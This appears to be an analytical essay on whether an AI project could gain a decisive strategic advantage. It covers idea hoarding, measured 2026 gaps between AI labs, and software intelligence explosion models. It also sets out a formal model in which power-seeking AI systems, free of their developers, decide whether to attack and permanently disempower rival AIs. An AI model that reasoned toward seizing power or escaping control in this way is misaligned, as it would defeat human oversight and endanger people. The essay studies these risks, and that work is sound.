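### How large a share the leader needs

The time a leader needs to hoard 3,000 ideas depends on its share of all discoveries and on the pace of discovery. In the table, the leader starts with no hoarded ideas.

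| Leader's share of all discoveries | Ten times the old pace (1,000 a year) | A hundred times the old pace (10,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 1 year |

A head start of 300 ideas shortens each of these times by a tenth. So at ten times the old pace, even a leader with a 30% share is far too slow for a takeoff of a few years. If the takeoff lasts three years and the leader starts 300 ideas ahead, a 30% share is enough only if progress runs at least 30 times as fast as before, and a 10% share only if it runs at least 90 times as fast.

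The table favors the leader in most respects. It assumes that rivals publish everything they find, never rediscover what the leader has hidden, and never steal it. If a second project made 20% of all discoveries and hoarded them too, a leader making 30% at ten times the old pace would gain on it by only 100 ideas a year and need 30 years instead of 10. Rediscovery is also likely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways knowledge could spread from the leading AI companies to poorer ones. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from public clues. Other companies may also put more effort into something just from learning that it is possible.

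The true times would be somewhat shorter than these, which ignore a slow rise in the leader's share. In Kokotajlo's model, a project makes progress in proportion to the ideas it can use, so the leader's share would rise as its hoard of ideas grew.

The bar of 3,000 is a guess. When a reader suggested that the ability to gain a DSA might depend on the ideas lead and not on clock time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He said it would be good to find data showing that the years needed for a DSA had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but nobody in the discussion had such data. If a DSA depends on the leader's *proportional* advantage, the bar would rise as the total stock of ideas grew, and a DSA would be harder to gain than the table suggests.

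### What is left of the argument

A reader objected that Kokotajlo had retracted too much, because the flaw did not disprove the claim in the essay's title that a soft takeoff *can* still lead to a DSA. Kokotajlo agreed about the title. But he thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because it implied that a DSA automatically becomes harder to get whenever many projects share in the progress. He gave no new figure to replace his 30%.

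He still thought that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a DSA. By the arithmetic above, this holds when progress is very fast, but fails at ten times the old pace unless the company's share rises steeply. A company could also do 30% of AI research without doing 30% of the strategically relevant research, because it might do only a tiny part of the research on engines, drugs and materials.

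The best remaining support for a lasting lead is that leaks may not speed up as much as research does. One reader of the review argued that hoarding gets easier if the ability to keep secrets stays roughly constant while discovery accelerates. Suppose the leader makes 30% of all discoveries and rivals learn a fifth of its secrets each year. At the old pace of 100 discoveries a year, the leader adds 30, and its hoard stops growing at 150, because a fifth of 150 is 30. At ten times the pace, the hoard levels off at 1,500, half of the 3,000 the leader needs. At a hundred times, it would level off at 15,000, and it passes 3,000 after little more than a year. But if leaks speed up exactly as research does, the hoard stops at 150 at every pace, far short of 3,000.

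Kokotajlo replied that slow leaks would definitely help the leader, though he could not tell whether they would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He still thought a DSA was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

How fast secrets would leak is still an open question. One reader of the original essay argued that stolen code may be of little use to a rival that has three months to learn to use it. Another expected AI to speed up that learning along with everything else. Comin and Hobijn found that countries have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, so diffusion sped up over two centuries in which invention did too. But the adoption of finished products by whole countries is a loose guide to the theft of secrets between AI companies. In a 2025 exchange under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo repeated that people leak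 and spy at a human pace, and Tom Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well.

The essay had underestimated how hard it would be for a secretive company to raise enough money. In the comments, Christiano repeated his point that selling a technology pays better than hoarding it, and added that a project needs the income to buy computers, energy and other people's inventions. In a booming economy, investors who could afford to fund a secret project one year might have far less money than its competitors' backers a few years later. Kokotajlo came to accept that a hoarding project's lead could shrink as its relative funding shrank. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested selling the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A company could then earn money and keep its secrets, though it would also be giving its rivals a useful tool.

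A government has a simpler solution. It can tax the whole economy and spend the revenue on a secret project, so the project's budget grows as the economy does. Christiano's doubts were about companies, and he wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. A large state, with its own army, industry and supplies, is also much closer to the case that the history supports, and it might plausibly do 30% of the world's relevant research.

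## How large the leads are in 2026, and whether AI research widens them

Kokotajlo had to guess how far ahead a leading AI project would be. By 2026, so many companies were selling or publishing AI models that outsiders could give the models the same tests and compare when they reached the same scores. They have measured the gaps between the leading American companies, between the United States and China, and between *closed* and *open-weight* models. A company keeps a closed model on its own computers and sells access to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy.

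### Closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best closed model led the best open model by an average of 8 points, and closed models had first reached the open model's score an average of four months earlier. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

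Eight points is also about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The lag in months looks shorter partly because Epoch AI counts near-ties as ties. It recalculates the scores on many random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. A strict comparison puts Kimi at least five months behind, but counting the two as tied shortens the lag. Under the strict rule, the average lag for 2026 up to May rises from four months to six.

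The lag also depends on the day of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Four other flagship open models, released between 2024 and December 2026, were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when their weights came out, with no clear trend.

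Gaps in points are harder to follow over time, because the tests change. On the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis scale, the best open model was nine points behind the best closed one in June 2026, according to the dataset *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla figures that put the gap at three points in September. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But Artificial Analysis changed the set of tests after September, so the last increase may be due mostly to the new tests rather than the models.

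Mozilla also estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using a different measure: the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete half the time. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. This extrapolation is weak because a follower that learns from the leader probably slows down as it gets close.

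*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work, because developers can tune their models to public tests. It is also about twice as long, which is enough to change whether a leader could complete a six-month takeoff before open models reach the point where it began.

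To match a leading company, an actor with a model's weights would also need enough chips to run very many copies of it. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored about 23 points below it.

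### The United States and China

Most of the best open models in 2026 were Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models was also roughly the gap between the United States and China. China's closed models did not change this in the spring. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, released the same day as the open Kimi K2.6, scored slightly below it on Epoch AI's index.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used benchmarks it chose itself and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the best models anywhere. The British government's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Semafor's *Open-weight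 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes the British result as a finding about hacking ability, so it may not apply to other skills.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it calls speculative, and that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. In 2025 it estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%, but its dataset covered only a minority of clusters. A country with a fifth of its rival's chips can keep its best model only a few months behind its rival's, but it would be much further behind if the contest depended on how many copies of a model each side could run.

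### The leading American companies

In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Each score's uncertainty range was about ten points wide, so the ranges all overlapped.

The lead among these companies has also changed hands. In late 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI then dominated the field for a while. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in the same way until late 2025. Because they had been rising slightly faster than OpenAI's before either speedup, Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. On 3 December 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model in Raschka's comparison.

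| Gap | Source | When | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to open | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months or 8 points; 6 months by the strict rule |
| Closed to open | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Closed to open | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Closed to open, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| United States to China | CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 months |
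| United States to China | AI Security Institute, in NDTV | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Among four US companies | Epoch AI | spring 2026 | about 4 points, within the uncertainty |

### Unreleased models, copying and simultaneous discoveries

All these figures compare publicly available models. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that the leading companies may have better unreleased ones. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower four months behind the released version is seven months behind the company, unless the follower also has an unreleased model.

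Counting unreleased models has already changed one important estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic based on unusually deep access to the company. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that reading no longer fit the data once METR added the internal models.

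Followers can shorten their lag by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this illicitly and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's Japanese news article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Anthropic's Claude, but that this explained only part of Kimi K3's quality. He estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and further behind in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Followers can distill only from outputs they can obtain, so a leader could prevent distillation of its best model by no longer selling it, but would lose income, as Christiano pointed out.

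In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their private models therefore probably have broadly similar abilities, at least in mathematics. But one company could have made its discovery months before the other and waited to announce it. The companies also did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weakness or equally difficult ones.

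### When AI research feeds on itself

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI systems start to do the research that improves them. In a *software intelligence explosion*, the feedback loop that Bostrom describes after the crossover runs through software alone, so progress speeds up without new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this loop could start once AI systems can do all the work of AI research.

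Better AI software does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find, so whether the loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson express the balance as r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month on the same chips. The doublings in quality then come faster and faster if r is above 1, at a steady pace if r equals 1, and more and more slowly if r is below 1.

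In symbols, software quality S grows as Cʳ, where C is the total research done so far, and C grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Software after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 21 times as good |
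| 1 | the same | 64 times as good |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 590 times as good |

According to Eth and Davidson, historical data on how fast research has improved AI algorithms suggest that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used 1.2 as a central value for r, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end of that range the loop fizzles out, and at the high end it accelerates sharply. But even a loop that slows down can produce a lot of progress first if it starts fast enough, as the top row shows.

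The main objection is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If thinking and experiments matter equally, a hundred times as much thinking on the same experimental chips gives only ten times as much research, and r has to exceed 2 before the loop speeds up. At r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 26% longer than the one before, and the software would be about 17 times as good after six months instead of 590 times. It is hard to tell from historical data how much chips matter, because companies added researchers and chips over the same years.

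Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If that compute falls exactly as fast as the software improves, the original condition, r above 1, applies again. This reply works for small experiments, but less well if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest their chips can train, because those tests use most of the chips however good the algorithms are. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, but Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use shorter training runs or improve existing models instead.

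In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best AI coding agents for three months. So at current levels, better AI labour is useful even without more chips. But the question was hypothetical, and it concerned agents that help people, which is far from full automation.

### Has the loop started?

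Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Taken literally, it implies a modest speed-up, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go about 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. AI can also speed up the work that people lead, so the actual speed-up could be higher.

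METR's estimate was higher. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it put the pace of Anthropic's capability gains at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's growing use in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

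nostalgebraist doubts the attribution. OpenAI's scores had sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. The usual explanation for that earlier change is that OpenAI had started large-scale *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems, and had used it to build models that reason at length. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply made the same change a year later. Epoch AI also dates a 90% acceleration of the whole field to April 2024. A doubling of pace can therefore happen without automated research, and the timing at Anthropic fits both explanations.

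OpenAI's data raise the same difficulty. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

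Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and spending on computers, and less to automation, though AI had made meaningful contributions to the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a similar account, in which OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it fixed the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary research and unused computing capacity took effect at once. If so, OpenAI had been catching up, and the acceleration should fade when the backlog runs out.

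The loss figures also can't show which company is ahead. Companies measure loss on different text, and reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, his post shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3.

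More direct tests show uneven progress. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved 33-fold. The best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5% on a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%, so the agents were mostly less cost-effective than people. Newer models have since replaced the ones METR tested.

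### Forecasts, and the case for slower change

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, expects the loop to arrive soon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the group's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

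In their takeoff model, coding labour and experimental computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run, and *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much it learns from each one. A company that automates only coding soon runs short of chips. After that, progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves its own taste faster than good ideas become hard to find. This is the same comparison as in Eth and Davidson's r, and the result depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured directly.

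The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rest on tidy benchmarks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and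 on open-ended ones.

Their point about organisations matters most for what a leader can do with its software. If hospitals, factories and armies take years to adopt a new system, a company with much better AI still has to wait, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. The point is weaker inside the AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly. At OpenAI, the value of the median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose by 62% from September to October 2026.

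The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks may matter more for the research itself. An AI system can check at once whether a change lowers a model's loss, so that kind of work resembles mathematics, where AI made sudden gains in 2026. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. The choice of which questions to study is much harder to check. If that choice limits progress, people will remain necessary for longer.

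### A six-month lead under different assumptions

Even if the loop starts, the leader may not pull away, because rivals may speed up too. Suppose two companies each make one unit of progress a month. The leader is six units ahead, so the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position. Now suppose automated research makes progress four times as fast. The table shows where the companies stand a year later.

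| Who speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap in progress | Time the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies, on the same day | 54 | 48 | 6 units | 1.5 months |
| Each company, on reaching the leader's present level | 54 | 30 | 24 units | 6 months |
| As above, but the follower copies everything after three months | 54 | 42 | 12 units | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 54 | 12 | 42 units | 42 months |

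In the first case, the acceleration comes from something both companies get at once, such as a coding agent on sale to everyone. The gap in progress stays at six units, but the follower covers it four times as fast, so the lead shrinks in clock time. Kokotajlo retracted his argument because of this effect.

The second case fits companies that develop their own tools and keep them private. The leader starts six months earlier and gains 24 units before the follower speeds up. The follower stays six months behind, but the gap in capability becomes much larger. Whether this leads to dominance depends on what the leader can do in those six months. If its software improved 590-fold in that time, as in the r = 1.2 example, the follower would face a far more capable opponent before its own loop began. With a 17-fold improvement, the leader's other resources would matter more.

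In the third case, copying always gives the follower what the leader had three months earlier, so the gap can't exceed three months of the leader's progress. The follower may be able to copy without theft, by buying access, distilling a released model or hiring a rival's staff.

The lead can grow without limit only if the follower can't speed up at all, even after it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The follower might lack the chips to run enough AI researchers, or the leader might have found something that the follower can't rediscover. Nathan Lambert identifies one possible source of such an advantage in his newsletter Interconnects (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). Closed companies could train their models directly on feedback from their users, and the makers of downloadable models mostly don't see such feedback.

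The American companies' recent history is closest to the second case. OpenAI sped up first, pulled ahead, and lost the lead when Anthropic sped up by a similar amount about a year later. Neither speedup was clearly due to automated research, so this history is only a rough guide to what would happen if one company automated its research first.

The gap between the United States and China has probably shrunk in months, but those months may represent more progress than the longer gap did. The British estimates of the gap fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, 4–7 months contain as much progress as 8–14 did before. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now". The calculation from METR's estimate is rough because it applies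 one company's pace to a measure of hacking ability. The number of months matters more for a rival trying to catch up, but the difference in what the two sides' systems can do would matter more if war broke out next week.

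## A model of attack, defence and head start

A six-month lead may be decisive if the leader can disable its rivals in a week, but it helps little if that takes a year. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, builds a formal model around this comparison between the length of the lead and the time needed to disable rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page dates the draft to 23 May 2023. The paper seems not to have been published in a journal, since the Center's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page lists a journal for the pair's other joint paper but none for this one.

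The model includes only power-seeking AI systems that can improve themselves. It doesn't cover a fight between AI and people, who have no takeoff and no lag.

### The condition for winning

The Lag-Attack-Defense model has four durations. *Takeoff time* is the time from an AI's creation until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An AI may reach this point before it is superintelligent, so the term differs slightly from Bostrom's. *Lag time* is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. *Attack time* and *defence time* are how long an AI needs to complete an attack or a defence after its takeoff ends.

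In the model, an attack by definition permanently disempowers any AI that has no defence in place, and a completed defence stops every attack. The model therefore assumes that an attack on an undefended AI succeeds and that the resulting control lasts. In the simplest version, the only open question is who finishes first.

Suppose the leader begins its takeoff on day 0. With TT for takeoff time, LT for lag, AT for attack and DT for defence, its attack lands on day TT + AT. The follower begins on day LT, so its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

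TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

For example, suppose the lag is 60 days, the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 10. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the attack lands on day 130 and the defence would be ready on day 170. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, the days are 1,030 and 1,070. The leader wins by 40 days in both cases.

The lag helps the leader even when defence is much quicker than attack. In this example the follower needs only a third as long to defend itself as its attacker needs to attack, but it is safe only if the attack takes more than 70 days. With a lag of four months, about the average in 2026 between the best closed and open models, even a very slow attack would succeed.

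Multiplying all three durations by the same number leaves the condition unchanged. If faster research cuts the lag, the attack and the defence to a tenth of their length, the same side wins. But an attack that needs factories or soldiers may not speed up as much as research does. With a lag of 6 days, a defence of 1 day and an attack that still takes 30 days, the follower survives. The time available can also shrink as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a formal model of agreements to hold back AI. In every variant that has a window for responding to a secret breakout, the window is shorter after 24 months than at the start.

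### From the condition to a probability

Nobody knows the three durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability. The simpler one uses only the order of the durations, from shortest to longest. There are six possible orders, and the table shows the weights they give each one for someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

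| Order, longest first | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the numbers |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the numbers |

The leader wins whenever the lag alone or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. This happens in four rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.92. In the other two rows, the leader wins only if the lag and defence together take longer than the attack. If the attack takes 10 days and the defence takes 3, a lag of 8 days is enough but a lag of 4 is not. The leader's probability of winning is therefore between 0.92 and 1.

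Almost all of this comes from the assumption about the lag. The three orders in which the lag is longer than the attack have a combined weight of 0.91. Someone who thought attacks would probably take longest, and put 0.90 on the last two rows, would learn only that the answer is between 0.10 and 1.

The other way is to give each duration a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). The leader wins when LT + DT − AT is above zero, and the probability of that follows from the rules for adding normal variables. Two examples give almost opposite answers:

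| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 60, SD 3 | mean 6, SD 1 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 1 |
| mean 15, SD 3 | mean 30, SD 3 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 0.003 |

The lower row is easy to check by hand, if the three durations are independent:

mean of LT + DT − AT = 15 + 3 − 30 = −12

SD = √(3² + 1² + 3²) = √19 ≈ 4.36

Zero is 12 / 4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable is at least that far above its mean about 0.3% of the time, so the published figure is right.

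It is also very confident for a forecast about machines that don't exist. An SD of 3 days on a mean lag of 15 days implies about 95% confidence that the lag will be between 9 and 21 days. If the SDs for lag and attack were 15 days instead of 3, the same means would give the leader a 29% chance. The model correctly combines beliefs about three durations, but those beliefs have to come from elsewhere, so neither 0.92 nor 0.003 is evidence about the world.

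### When the AIs can choose

So far the leader always attacks and the follower always defends. In a richer version, each AI does whatever has the highest expected value by its own lights. Let p be the leader's own estimate of its chance of winning, and let W, F and N be the value it places on winning, on attacking and failing, and on not attacking. It attacks if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > N

which is the same as

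p / (1 − p) > (N − F) / (W − N)

The right-hand side is the loss from a failed attack divided by the gain from victory. At p = 0.92 the left-hand side is 11.5, so the leader attacks unless the loss would be more than 11.5 times the gain. At p = 0.5 it holds back if the loss would exceed the gain. A leader that doubts its chances may therefore leave a beatable rival alone.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a failed attack to do the leader only modest harm, mainly through lost trade and some retaliation. They expect a successful one to bring a large gain, because a surviving rival might obstruct the leader or attack it later. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless the penalty for failing is substantial. The follower should nearly always defend, since a failed defence leaves it no worse off than not defending.

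But the model ends after one exchange. In a longer contest, a leader that had spent its time on the attack would have no defence if the attack failed. The follower, now protected, could prepare its own attack, and would win that round if attacks were quicker to prepare than defences. The leader would then lose everything, so it might do better to build a defence first.

Swapping the two AIs' roles changes little. If the follower attacks and the leader defends, the lag counts against the attacker, which succeeds only if LT + AT < DT. With a lag of 60 days and an attack that takes 30 days, the leader's defence would have to take more than 90 days. Attacking would also leave the follower undefended if the leader struck first, so the follower usually does better to defend.

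Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a bigger difference. Suppose an AI is sure that the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and that an attack takes a few weeks and a defence less. Its attack will succeed only if it is ahead, so its chance of success drops from near certainty to one half. There is also an even chance that a rival is six months ahead and preparing to attack, which makes a defence far more valuable.

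This uncertainty is realistic, at least among the leading American companies, whose released models were too close to rank reliably in the spring of 2026. An AI with access to its rivals' networks might know much more.

Scholars of war, though, often see uncertainty as a cause of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war harms both sides, they should prefer a bargain that reflects their strength, but that bargaining can fail when each side hides or exaggerates its strength, or when neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs in their model don't bargain, and admit that this is why uncertainty in the model can only deter attacks, not cause them. They defend the assumption using Fearon's conditions for bargaining to fail. They argue that a leader would still gain by attacking a follower that had made concessions,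 so the follower has no reason to make any.

That reasoning is weaker if AI systems can make promises that others can check, for instance by letting rivals inspect their code. They could then settle without a fight. Several might survive, or they might set up a common authority that would itself be a singleton. Goldstein's later paper on war between AI and humanity (2025) centres on bargaining, and failures of information and commitment are again the main causes of war.

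### Several rivals

To end up alone, the leader has to beat every rival, so it has to meet the condition AT < LT + DT once for each of them. If its chance against each is 0.92 and the contests are independent, its chance against five is

0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66

and against ten it is about 0.43.

The contests are probably not independent. Rivals may run similar software, so that one method of attack works against all of them or none. Suppose there is a 0.94 chance that the leader has found such a method, and that it then beats each rival with probability 0.98. The chance of beating any one rival is still 0.92, but the chance of beating all five is 0.94 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.85. Rivals also lag the leader by different amounts. A leader that can beat a rival two months behind can probably beat one two years behind, so the outcome depends mostly on the nearest rival.

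Other effects make the leader's task harder than the multiplication suggests. The leader has to divide its resources among several attacks, which lengthens each one, so 0.92 is too high for each contest. Rivals might also share a working defence. Since some corrections raise the 0.66 and others lower it, the figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly a high chance of beating one rival can fall when the leader has to beat several.

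Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect each AI to be more cautious when it has many rivals, because it must guard against more possible attackers and is less likely to win. Experiments with current language models give that idea little support, though they are a poor test of it. In the war games in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 51 of the 65 wars among several agents had more than one attacker in the same period, while wars in the basic version of the game split about evenly between one attacker and two. With more players, two are more likely to attack at once by coincidence, so the difference does not necessarily mean that each agent was more aggressive.

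### How this fits with Bostrom

Bostrom treats the speed of takeoff as central, but in this model it cancels out. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the cancellation depends on assumptions that Bostrom doesn't make.

The model assumes that the leader and the follower take equally long to go through takeoff. If the follower's takeoff is d days shorter, perhaps because it copies the leader's methods, the leader needs AT < LT + DT − d. With the earlier figures of a 60-day lag, a 30-day attack and a 10-day defence, the leader wins only if d is less than 40. A follower whose takeoff is 10% shorter saves 10 days in a 100-day takeoff and still loses, but it saves 100 days in a 1,000-day takeoff and survives. The length of takeoff therefore matters when the two differ in speed, because a longer one gives a faster follower more time to catch up and a slower one, short of chips, more time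 to fall behind.

The model also treats the end of takeoff as a threshold before which an AI can neither attack nor defend itself. In a 20-year takeoff with a lag of 60 days, the follower has completed more than 99% of its own takeoff when the leader finishes, yet in the model it cannot defend itself for another 70 days. In reality it would have had years to prepare while nearly as capable as the leader, as Bostrom assumes when he says that a slow takeoff would leave several projects running in parallel.

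Economists who study conflict often model the chance of victory as depending on each side's strength. In the simplest such formula, a side with strength A facing strength B wins with probability A / (A + B). A leader 10% stronger than its rival then has a 52% chance, and one 16 times as strong has a 94% chance. A slow takeoff tends to produce a small advantage and a fast takeoff a large one, so takeoff speed matters again, as it does for Bostrom. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that dropping the assumption of certain outcomes also means giving up the claim that the shape of takeoff is irrelevant.

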